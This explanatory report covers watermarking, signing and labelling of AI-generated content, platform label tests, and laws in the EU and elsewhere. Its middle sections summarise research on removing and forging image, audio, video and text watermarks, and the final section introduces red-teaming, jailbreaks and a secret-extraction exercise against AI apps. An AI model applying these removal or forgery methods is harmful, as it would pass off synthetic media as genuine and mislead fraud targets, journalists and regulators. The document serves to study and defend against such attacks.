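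Signing at the moment of capture began earlier but has spread less visibly. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Dream machine* reports that most major camera makers supported the standard by late 2025, though that doesn't show how many photographers use it. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to sign photos in its own camera app. In May 2026, Richardson and Kohli announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that signed video would follow on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Meta has said that Instagram will label photos and videos that carry these credentials as captured by a camera.

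Anyone can now check for some of these marks. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 6 October 2026, and people can also ask about a file in Gemini, Google Search or Chrome. The detector accepts images, video and audio but bans bulk checking by software, so a platform can't use it to screen uploads. OpenAI's public checker also accepts PDFs, and developers can connect their own programs to it. Meta has released a research demonstration that checks whether an image came from Meta AI, according to Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

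Each checker covers only some generators. When Google's detector opened, it recognised marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and support for Apple's models was due "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). ElevenLabs was not on the list, although it had announced its adoption of SynthID in May. If a fraudster had cloned the director's voice with ElevenLabs, the accountant could not have relied on Google's detector to identify the fake. In August, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found public detectors for six of the thirteen companies it examined. The EU's code of practice sets a deadline for making marks interoperable, so that people don't have to try several checkers.

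### What platforms do with the signals

Most people will never upload a picture to a checker, so they depend on social media platforms to read the marks and show a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found that nine platforms say they look for signals such as metadata or content credentials.

In March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Part of the problem was that Meta didn't seem to be attaching C2PA metadata to images from its own AI.

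Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test in September, with 17 images and videos from ten tools. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

Instagram's result looks like a big improvement on March, but this test was small and used different tools. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal, so missing marks explain only a few of the failures. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, which both carried it. YouTube also missed OpenAI's video, although according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, it had labelled everything from OpenAI in March. The platforms disclose little about how they detect AI content, so outsiders can only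 guess why.

Platforms could also pass the information on when someone downloads a post, but only TikTok consistently did so, by adding a record of its own AI label to the file. A picture saved from another platform has often lost its metadata, so the next site has to detect the watermark or rely on the user to declare that the picture is AI-generated.

Labels are also less common on posts about subjects where mistaking a fake for the real thing would matter more. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three of the researchers examined a random sample of the posts. They identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which had a platform label. The sample is small, and the reviewers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The study can't establish whether the platforms overlooked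 signals in the other 29 or whether those posts no longer had any.

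## Whether watermarks can be removed or forged, and what a result proves

A watermark can mislead people in two ways. Removal makes synthetic content pass as unmarked. Forgery puts a mark on content that its supposed maker never produced, so a genuine photograph looks synthetic or an offensive picture appears to come from the wrong company. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, define the two attacks on pictures like this:

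removal: D(w + δ) = 0 and d(w + δ, w) ≤ ε

forgery: D(b + δ) = 1 and d(b + δ, b) ≤ ε

D is the detector's answer, 1 if it finds a mark and 0 if it doesn't. w is the marked picture, b is the unmarked one, and δ is the attacker's change. The function d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Without that limit, an attacker could trivially remove the mark by painting the picture black.

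Watermarks can also disappear without an attack, because platforms compress and resize almost everything. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) argue in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* that a watermark's usefulness depends on surviving this everyday processing, and its security on surviving deliberate attacks. Google's reported 99.7% detection rate after full-strength edits measures only usefulness.

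### What an attacker has to work with

Gowal and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the watermarking system, the secrets they hold, and their computing power. The table lists some typical attackers, from weakest to strongest.

| What the attacker has | Who could be in that position |
|---|---|
| Marked files only | Anyone who uses the generator |
| Answers from the detector as well | Anyone, if the company offers a public checker |
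| The same picture with and without its mark | A company that pays to have its own pictures marked |
| The watermarking software or the secret key | Anyone, if the developer publishes them; otherwise an insider or a thief |

Google tries to defend against stronger attackers than it expects to face. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and mainly aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale.

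A watermarking system can become easier to attack after its release. When Google's team described SynthID-Image in 2025, only trusted testers could check pictures for the mark, but now anyone can through Gemini or Google's public detector. The detector's ban on bulk checking limits how much an attacker can learn from it. Google can also update the detector when a new attack appears, but it can't change the marks in pictures already in circulation.

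### The argument that removal is always possible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermarking scheme can withstand a determined attacker, even if the key stays secret. Their proof concerns strong watermarks, defined as ones that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without clearly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, such as copying or light editing.

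It starts from what the attacker needs. A student with a marked essay doesn't have to preserve its meaning, because any other essay that would get the same grade will do. The proof then relies on two premises:

- The attacker can judge quality, so they can tell whether a changed essay is at least as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and a series of such changes can lead from any good essay to any other.

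If both hold, the argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker makes a small random change to the marked essay.
2. They keep the change if the essay is still as good, and undo it if not.
3. They repeat this many times, which amounts to a random walk through the set of good essays.
4. After enough steps, the essay they reach no longer depends on the one they started from. It depends only on the kind of changes they make and on how they judge quality, and neither has anything to do with the secret key.
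5. The detector therefore treats the final essay like one written by somebody who never saw the marked version, and flags it only at its false positive rate.

A detector needs a low false positive rate to be useful, and this helps the attacker. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unmarked essays, the attacker's final essay escapes detection with a probability of about 99.9%. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half that probability, because it covers only marked essays of at least median quality. The attacker needs a number of attempts at most proportional to t/p, where t is the number of steps in the walk before the essay is nearly independent of the original, and p is the chance that a change preserves quality.

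The walk can't begin when a prompt has only one good answer, but a watermark can't work there either. After "2 + 2 =", for example, there is only one good next token. When a prompt has several good answers, a company can hide a mark in the choice between them, but that choice also gives an attacker room to move away from the mark.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarking schemes. On the green-list scheme, it cut the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the texts only slightly worse. The ratings include only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark. The team expects attackers to gain a further advantage, because better models will also be better judges of quality.

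### How well the premises hold

The conclusion follows from its two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, using watermarked texts from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

To test whether a heavily edited answer can still be traced to its original, the researchers took two answers to the same prompt and changed one of them up to 1,000 times. They then asked a language model which answer the result had come from. The model was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Stronger models solved the remaining 53. The final score of 100% is inflated because the stronger models were given only the failures, but the first model's result is enough to show that the edited text could usually be traced to its original.

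This weakens the proof more than it weakens the attack, because an essay can keep its topic and structure and still lose its watermark. In the same study, one type of change removed one scheme's watermark from 75% of texts, although the models could always identify where the texts had come from.

The premise about judging quality did worse. People rated 795 changed texts, and the best automatic judge had an F1 score of 77% when compared with their ratings, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The text gets worse step by step if a judge approves bad changes, and the walk stalls if it rejects good ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small steps can connect all good texts. A story like *Star Wars* could hardly turn into one like *The Lord of the Rings* without passing through a muddled mixture of both.

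On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts. The figure fell to about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse, and the most successful combination of scheme and type of change reached 49%. Ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts per combination, so the individual figures are rough. The attacks could also be slow, with one type of change taking 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for the 100 steps allowed.

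Longer texts are probably harder to attack, because they need more changes and the judge can make a mistake on each one. Zhang and colleagues' attack still removed the mark from texts of over 400 tokens, but that test did not measure the quality of the resulting texts.

The general attack was slow and unreliable in 2025, but this is weak evidence that watermarks are hard to remove, because language models have improved since then and an attack designed for one kind of watermark can be much more efficient. An attacker who has an equally good model that adds no watermark doesn't need to remove anything and can ask that model for a new essay.

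Still, most people who share AI-generated content probably never try to hide where it came from. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful against people who make little effort to evade them, and for keeping AI-generated text out of training data. A watermark can catch a student who pastes an answer straight into an essay, even if a careful fraudster could avoid detection.

### Recent tests on pictures, sound and video

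In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked nine published image watermarking schemes, using 100 pictures for each. Eight of the schemes hide a string of bits in the picture. For those eight, the strongest attack cut the share of bits the detector read correctly from 99.8% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In August 2026, they reported the same kind of test on Google's deployed watermark. They generated 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, attacked them in nine ways and asked Gemini whether each picture still carried the mark. Eight attacks removed it from all 20 pictures, and the ninth removed it from none.

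Twenty pictures is a small sample, but an attack that works on fewer than 86% of pictures would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Some of the eight attacks clearly lowered image quality, one of them severely, while the best scored almost as well on quality as the attack that failed. Gemini returned only a verdict, so the test doesn't show how far the pictures fell below the detector's threshold.

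This is consistent with Google's own figures, which cover only ordinary edits. Gowal and colleagues had also tested their watermark against the type of attack that failed. But the result casts doubt on the goal of making large-scale attacks too expensive, because none of the attacks needed access to the detector and the fastest took half a second per picture.

Bistroń and Piotrowski explain why AI tools are a special problem for watermarks. Compression weakens a mark, but an AI tool that redraws a picture produces a new one with the same content that may not carry the mark. These tools also get better at this as image generators improve, without any extra effort from an attacker. People also use them for innocent reasons, such as restoring old photographs, so some marks will disappear by accident.

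Audio watermarks can also be removed. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement*, tested six watermarking schemes on 200 recordings of people reading English aloud. Speech enhancement is software that removes noise from recordings. Four enhancement programs left between 93% and 99.7% of the marks detectable on average, at a false positive rate of 1%. Two others, which rebuild the voice, erased nearly all the marks of five schemes, including one that the commercial voice generator Chatterbox adds by default.

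The sixth scheme ties its mark more closely to the structure of the voice, but it alters the sound more than the other schemes do. About 28% of its marks survived one of these two programs and 9.5% survived the other. Zhong and colleagues also used the two programs in a deliberate attack. At most 23.5% of this scheme's marks survived the milder version and 8% the stronger one, while almost none of the other five schemes' marks survived. Zhong and colleagues did not test the audio version of SynthID.

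A watermark in the cloned voice message sent to the accountant could disappear without the fraudster doing anything, if noise-removal software rebuilt the voice along the way. The same processing can make a genuine caller sound synthetic to a content-based detector.

On short, small clips, Cao and colleagues' strongest attack also reduced the share of bits read correctly to about 50% for two video watermarks, which is no better than guessing. Reducing the share further does not always help the attacker. Another attack left only 17% of the bits correct in one scheme, so a detector that flipped every bit would get 83% of them right.

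Forgery tests cover fewer systems. Zhu and colleagues ran three forgery attacks on seven existing image schemes that add the mark during generation. At a false positive rate of 1%, detectors accepted between 48% and 100% of the forgeries made with the most effective attack on each scheme. For Gaussian Shading, which hides its mark in the starting noise, they accepted all of them. An attacker may need only one marked picture to forge a mark. None of these studies tried to forge Google's watermark, so the August test is evidence only about removal.

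### Defences and what they were tested against

Zhu and colleagues also propose a scheme that better resists both attacks. It changes where the mark goes and when the generator adds it according to what the picture shows, so a pattern copied from a picture of a dog should not fit a picture of a bridge.

Their detector also checks for a reversed pattern, because some removal attacks push the mark towards its opposite. Suppose again that a detector compares 1,000 values, about 500 of which would match by chance. A picture with 300 matches is as unusual as one with 700, so a very low count is also evidence of a mark.

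The table shows how the schemes did against the attack that suited each one best, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Seven existing schemes | Proposed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that survived removal | 0–1% | 18% |
| Forgeries accepted | 48–100% | 37% |

Zhu and colleagues describe this worst-case robustness as "still not satisfactory", and the true robustness may be lower. They tested six existing attacks on 100 pairs of pictures and assumed that the attacker didn't know how the new scheme works. They have since published the code, so a real attacker could study it.

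Cao and colleagues suggest looking for signs of tampering instead of the lost watermark. Their software has the original generator redraw a picture and measures how much it changes, since tampered pictures usually change more. For one watermarking scheme it caught over 90% of tampered pictures with few false alarms, but for others the scores of tampered and untouched pictures overlapped, especially after the faster of the team's two attacks. They tested it only against their own attacks and compared tampered pictures only with untouched watermarked ones, so it isn't clear how often it would flag a genuine photograph that someone had resized.

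To make forgery harder, Google designed SynthID-Image so that each mark depends on the picture that contains it. If the detector also required a match with a stored fingerprint, a forger could not pass off an ordinary photograph as Google's work just by adding the mark. But the detector would also reject properly marked pictures whose records Google had deleted, so Google would have to choose between missing more synthetic pictures and accepting more forgeries.

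### What a missing mark means

Suppose that half of 1,000 pictures are synthetic, 60% of the synthetic ones come from generators that mark their output, and 95% of those marks survive. Then 300 of the 500 synthetic pictures start with a mark and 285 keep it, which leaves 215 without one. The 500 genuine pictures have no mark either, so 215 of the 715 unmarked pictures are synthetic. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic from 50% to about 30%, but does not show that the picture is genuine.

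The general formula, ignoring false alarms, is:

share of unmarked pictures that are synthetic = s(1 − mr) / (s(1 − mr) + 1 − s)

Here s is the share of all pictures that are synthetic, m is the share of synthetic pictures that come from generators that add watermarks, and r is the share of watermarks that survive. The formula gives these results when s is 50%.

| Synthetic pictures from generators that mark | Marks that survive | Unmarked pictures that are synthetic |
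|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 41% |
| 60% | 95% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | 29% |
| 90% | 95% | 13% |

Once marks survive ordinary use, coverage matters more than robustness. Making every mark indestructible would lower the 30% by only about one percentage point, while getting more generators to mark their output would lower it to 13%. A checker can read only some companies' marks, so for somebody who uses a single checker, m is the share of synthetic pictures that come from the generators it covers, which may be much lower than 60%.

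These are averages over everybody who posts pictures. A person who wants to deceive can pick a generator that doesn't mark its output, or remove the mark, and then m or r is close to zero. For pictures from such people, which worry people most, a missing mark barely changes the chance from its starting 50%.

### What a found mark proves

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. In the same set of 1,000 pictures, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag 285 marked synthetic pictures and wrongly flag an average of about 0.5 genuine ones. More than 99% of the pictures it flagged would be synthetic.

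Light AI editing makes a mark weaker evidence that a picture is synthetic, because a retouched photograph can carry the same mark as a wholly synthetic picture. If people had retouched 5% of the genuine photographs with an AI tool that adds the mark, another 25 pictures would carry it, and the share of pictures with a detected mark that are synthetic would fall to about 92%. Gowal and colleagues expect that detectors will need better ways to handle partly marked content.

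Forgery matters most when people are already arguing about a picture, because someone then has a reason to fool the detector. Suppose a newsroom examines 100 disputed photographs of politicians, 80 genuine and 20 synthetic. If 10 of the synthetic ones still carry a watermark and supporters have forged watermarks on 10 of the genuine ones, only half of the photographs with a watermark are synthetic, even though the detector works as well as it did before the forgeries.

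At most, detecting a watermark shows that the file probably passed through a particular company's tool. It doesn't show who used the tool, how much of the content the tool changed, or whether the event in the picture happened.

People can exploit this uncertainty to dismiss genuine evidence. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video is a deepfake, and the claim becomes more believable as the public learns how good deepfakes are. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. The politician can make the claim without a watermark, and the lack of one doesn't disprove it, because many deepfakes have none. But a forged watermark on the genuine video would look like proof that it was fake.

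A journalist could accidentally make a genuine recording look AI-generated. If they use an AI tool that watermarks its output to brighten dark footage or clear up muffled sound, the published version will carry an AI watermark. Producing the unmarked original helps but doesn't prove that the recording is genuine, since someone could have removed the watermark from a synthetic video and presented the result as the original. A recording signed by the camera would be better evidence, as would a second recording of the same event by somebody else.

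## What the law requires of AI developers and publishers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duties of marking and labelling synthetic content between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses such a system, as a newspaper, an advertising agency or a town council might. The Act's definition of a deployer, which IPTC (2026) quotes, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who posts a deepfake for fun has no duty under this law to label it.

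Providers must mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, in a format that software can read and detect. A company outside the EU has the same duty if people in the EU use the output, according to Garina (2026) in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. A company that builds another firm's model into its own branded product may also count as a provider, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

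The Act exempts uses that the law authorises for investigating crime, and systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. A spelling checker therefore needs no mark, but an image generator does. People can disagree about whether using AI to remove a dustbin from the edge of a photograph is a substantial change.

Deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. The Act's definition covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls "existing" the key word. On that reading, a lifelike portrait of somebody who doesn't exist is not a deepfake, though its provider must still mark it. In an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the notice can be discreet enough not to spoil it.

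Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as elections, public health or consumer safety. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it, as when a newspaper prints an AI-drafted article that an editor has checked. Barnes & Thornburg warn that a grammar check doesn't count as review. They add that deployers must still label a deepfake visibly even if the provider has put a hidden mark in it.

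Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to add marks, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026). For those four months, a publisher could have to label a deepfake even though the generator that made it could lawfully leave it unmarked.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The Act applies the higher figure to large companies and the lower one to small ones, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

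The European Commission published its guidelines on interpreting Article 50 on 20 July, 13 days before the article's duties began. According to the cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after the Commission formally adopted them in all EU languages. Companies therefore probably had to start complying before the guidelines formally applied. The Commission has since adopted the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) and published translations.

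### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), written by six independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 June, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission, a company that signs can rely on the Code's measures to show that it complies, while one that doesn't must convince national regulators that its own measures are adequate. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, even for a signatory.

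For images, audio and video, the Code requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. It doesn't name a metadata format, but IPTC concludes that only C2PA fits the description. In future, a company may use a different method, even a single technique, if it can prove that it works at least as well.

Plain text needs only the watermark, because there is no file to hold the metadata. A PDF or Word document can hold metadata, so it needs both. A chatbot answer may therefore gain a second mark when the user exports it. Plain text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs neither, so a generator may lawfully leave a short phishing e-mail or fake product review unmarked.

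Signatories must try to preserve metadata already in a file when a user uploads it for editing, and must forbid users to remove it. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that compliance downstream "cannot be guaranteed". For open-source systems, signatories need only mention good practice in the documentation, which is a weak safeguard against a fraudster who can download the model and change how it runs.

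The Code also requires each signatory to offer a detector for its own marks:

- The detector must be free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, if running the detector is expensive.
- Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must get free access without any limit on volume. Google's public detector bans bulk checking, so Google has to offer these groups another route.
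- If the public may see the content, the public must be able to use the detector. Watermarks in plain text are the exception. Companies may limit those detectors to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable.
- The company must delete whatever people submit as soon as the check is finished. It may keep minimal records, such as traffic logs, for security.
- A user can ask for a signed copy of the result that identifies the file and the time of the check.

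Without the deletion rule, somebody like the accountant would have to leave a copy of a confidential message with an outside company. The signed result could help if the firm later has to explain to its bank or insurer why it did or didn't pay.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can agree on a common way for software to query every company's detector, or run a shared detector that other signatories can join. They can also add a "signpost", a second mark that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use. The Code allows other solutions that work comparably well. With a signpost, a checker wouldn't have to try every detector, but an attacker would also know which watermark to remove. The Code calls for safeguards against misuse but doesn't specify them.

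The EU's rules make content-based detection optional. Bontcheva and colleagues write that such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's standards, and companies that offer them may restrict the results to experts. The rules therefore rely on marks, even though marks can't identify content from a generator that never added them.

The second part of the Code sets out how deployers should label content. A label must contain the letters "AI" and be visible at first sight, without a click. The EU offers free icons, and in user tests, those with an added word such as "modified" were clearer than those without. In a video, the label has to appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that people who see only a clip may still notice it. A deepfake audio recording has to open with a spoken notice or a distinctive sound that the company has explained to the public.

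### Whether present techniques meet the four standards

Providers' technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically ...". The Code explains each of the four words and applies them to a company's techniques as a whole, so one technique can make up for another's weakness.

Under the Code, a solution is effective if people can access and understand the result of a check, but the Code sets no numerical threshold for this. Google's and OpenAI's public checkers meet much of this requirement for images and audio, although each detects only some companies' marks. Text marks do not meet it for most readers, who have no access to the detectors.

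A reliable solution distinguishes a company's own unaltered output from other content, whatever the output's length or subject. Image watermarks come close to this standard, but text watermarks are still unreliable in short answers. The Code requires low error rates but sets no maximum.

Robustness is the hardest standard to meet. Under the Code, ordinary handling includes screenshots, compression, paraphrasing, translating a text back and forth, and printing and scanning. A screenshot discards signed metadata, and translation by another program removes a text watermark. Google's image watermark survives most ordinary edits but failed against most deliberate attacks in one small test. The Code also asks companies to assess deliberate attacks, including forgery, but lets each company decide which attacks are plausible.

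Signed metadata is already interoperable because any program can check it against a published standard. Watermarks are interoperable only where companies share a system such as SynthID, though the February deadline should change that.

IPTC concludes that no technical solution currently meets all four standards. That doesn't put every company in breach, because the law requires only what is technically feasible, taking costs and the state of the art into account. But nobody has settled what counts as feasible. Garina notes that companies will at first test their marks by their own methods, because there are no widely accepted benchmarks. Suppose one company's text watermark is detectable in 60% of answers and another's in 90%. The first could argue that a stronger mark would make its answers worse, and a regulator would find it hard to prove otherwise until common tests exist.

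### Who signed

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers, as did the image company Black Forest Labs and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. In September, the European Commission's list (2026) had 95 signatories for that part and 192 for the part on labelling, with some names on both. The signatories for labelling include Lufthansa, Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

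Amazon, Apple, xAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs were missing from the providers' list. Companies can still sign, so their absence doesn't show that they refused. They may also mark their output without signing. Amazon was already using invisible watermarks in 2025, and ElevenLabs has announced that it will adopt SynthID. Garina expects that companies outside the Code may face closer scrutiny.

Meta signed with reservations. In Meta's statement, Reinisch warned that a growing number of labels and disclosures would overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. The final Code is looser than the first draft of December 2025, according to the National Law Review. The draft made several layers of marking mandatory for all content, including plain text. It also required content-based detection and a built-in option for users to add a visible label, both of which are now voluntary.

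### India, China, California and South Korea

Four other governments have rules of the same kind. The table sets them beside the EU's.

| Law | Main duty | Who bears it | In force from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, labelling measures | Visible or audible label, plus hidden metadata | AI services, platforms and users | 1 September 2025 | Set by existing laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Notice that output is AI-generated | Companies offering generative AI | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) |
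| India, amended IT Rules | Label, plus permanent metadata | AI services and large social media platforms | 20 February 2026 | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |
| EU, Article 50 | Hidden mark, plus label on deepfakes and some text | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Hidden disclosure and a free detector | Generators with over 1 million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

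The laws differ most in what they require of the platforms where people come across synthetic content. Article 50 does not require platforms to read marks. The Code only encourages them to preserve metadata, although a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks.

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require platforms to check the metadata of uploads. If the metadata identifies a file as synthetic, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If it doesn't, but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If neither applies, but the platform finds other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This grading gives viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is, which a plain "AI" label doesn't. The Measures also cover text and forbid maliciously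 removing or forging labels.

India's rules apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic audio, pictures and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. The definition excludes text by itself and routine editing. A service that lets people create such content must label it and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Social media platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content.

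Checking the uploader's answer is the difficult part. If an uploader lies about an unmarked file, the platform's software can usually catch the lie only with content-based detection, which the EU's experts considered too immature to rely on. On a platform with 10 million genuine uploads a day, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly classify 100,000 of them as synthetic. Platforms may accept such errors because a platform that knowingly lets unlabelled fakes through risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users post. False positives may also be more common in Indian languages that are rare in detectors' training data.

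California's law covers pictures, sound and video but not text, so Barnes & Thornburg point out that it can't be the reason for Anthropic's text watermark. The hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also let users add a visible disclosure. A 2025 amendment requires large platforms to detect this data and show it to users from January 2027, and covers makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

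South Korea's law is the mildest. Companies must tell users that a product runs on generative AI and that its output is synthetic, and must make this clear for sound and pictures that are hard to tell from real ones. People who only use the product have no such duty. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

### Whether a marking duty is worth having

In *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the EU's rules by saying that people have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. The practical argument is that most people who post synthetic content probably aren't trying to fool anyone, and many of them use a few popular services. When one of these services marks its output, the marks cover everything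 its users make and take little extra computing time. Google's text watermark, for example, barely slowed a test model. Smaller firms can rely on the marks of the company whose model they use.

A law can also make it easier for companies to adopt watermarks. A student choosing between two chatbots has a reason to prefer the one without a watermark, so the first company to add one may lose customers. This disadvantage mostly disappears if every company has to add one. Once watermarks survive ordinary use, marking more AI-generated content also helps more than making the marks harder to remove.

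A marking law cannot stop a determined fraudster from running a program at home that adds no mark. The main objection to the law is therefore that the duty misses the people who do the most harm. But some fraudsters will use a popular service because it is easy, and a bank or messaging app could read the mark in what they make.

Marking could also make the remaining fakes more convincing. The more synthetic content carries a mark, the more natural it becomes to take an unmarked video for a real one, which would help a careful fraudster. When checkers and platforms report results, "no mark found" is less misleading than "not AI". But this wording does less for somebody scrolling through a feed, where an unmarked fake and a genuine video both appear without a label.

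Meta's worry about too many labels applies to platforms that turn every hidden mark into a visible label. It doesn't apply to the marks themselves, which nobody sees, and the EU's labelling duty is fairly narrow. If a lightly retouched holiday photo gets the same label as a wholly synthetic video, people may learn to ignore both. The EU's separate icons for "generated" and "modified" are one remedy, but platforms can use them correctly only if the mark records how much the AI changed, and the Code leaves that information optional.

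Marking AI-generated content can also threaten privacy. A unique identifier in a file, like those India and California require, could let investigators trace a cloned voice to the customer who made it, if the service keeps records. It could also let a government trace a satirical video to its author. The EU's Code avoids much of this risk by encouraging companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata, but this also makes the mark less useful for catching fraudsters.

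## What red-teaming is and how a structured exercise is run

Red-teaming is a planned attack on an AI system under agreed rules. It can help the developer of a generator prevent it from producing harmful content, which marking rules don't do. According to Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety*, the US military first used the term in scenario exercises where the "red team" was the Soviet Union, and cybersecurity professionals later borrowed it for people who look for flaws in a network by imitating attackers.

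Red-teamers often attack an AI model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets past those safeguards, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour.

### Benchmarks, capability evaluations, penetration tests and audits

People often confuse red-teaming with four other exercises. The company whose voice-cloning program imitated the accountant's director could run any of them to investigate whether customers can clone somebody's voice without consent.

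| Exercise | What the testers do | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Send 500 fixed requests for a clone without consent | How often the program refuses those requests |
| Capability evaluation | Turn the safeguards off and compare the clones with the real voices | How convincing the clones are |
| Penetration test | Try to break into the company's servers | Whether an outsider could steal customers' recordings |
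| Audit | Check the company's records against a law or its own policy | Whether staff follow the rules on consent |
| Red-teaming | Try every permitted way to get a clone without consent | How a determined customer could get one |

Benchmark results are easy to compare because every model gets the same questions. But a developer can train a model to refuse those 500 requests, and the model may still comply when a fraudster words the request differently.

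A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and testers usually want the safeguards off because refusals would hide the model's abilities. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, described two types. Human uplift evaluations measure how much a model helps people with harmful tasks compared with existing tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations test models that plan ahead and use tools. Weak safeguards matter little if a model can't do anything dangerous, so an institute needs both capability evaluations and red-teaming to judge a risk.

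AI safety institutes classify some exercises differently. If a program sends a model 5,000 stored attacks, Japan's institute counts this as red-teaming with an automated tool, while the UK's institute lists tests on existing datasets separately from red-teaming. Such a test is closer to a benchmark, because the program sends the same attacks whatever the model answers. It becomes red-teaming when a person or another AI model uses the answers to design the next attack.

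A study in which volunteers try to plan a crime using a model with its safeguards turned off is a capability evaluation rather than an attack, because the volunteers have no safeguards to get past.

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked testers to extract secret text from simulated AI apps, a format borrowed from hacking contests. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), the rules forbade brute force and attempts to overload the apps. The testers mostly had to extract the secret through conversation, so the exercise was red-teaming rather than a penetration test.

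### Planning the attack

An engineer who informally tests a model for an afternoon may find a serious flaw, but that won't show how often the attack works or whether a later fix has stopped it. In a structured exercise, the organisers write down in advance what counts as a success, log every attempt, and agree on how to grade the results. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into 15 steps, from the decision to form a team to the follow-up after a fix.

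The organisers start by describing the harm they want to prevent in terms specific enough to test, such as "a customer clones the voice of a living person who has not agreed" rather than "misuse". They also decide which attackers to imitate, since a curious teenager and an organised fraud gang differ in time, money and skill. Japan's AI safety institute recommends involving people who know the product's field. For a health product, that could mean doctors, pharmacists and lawyers.

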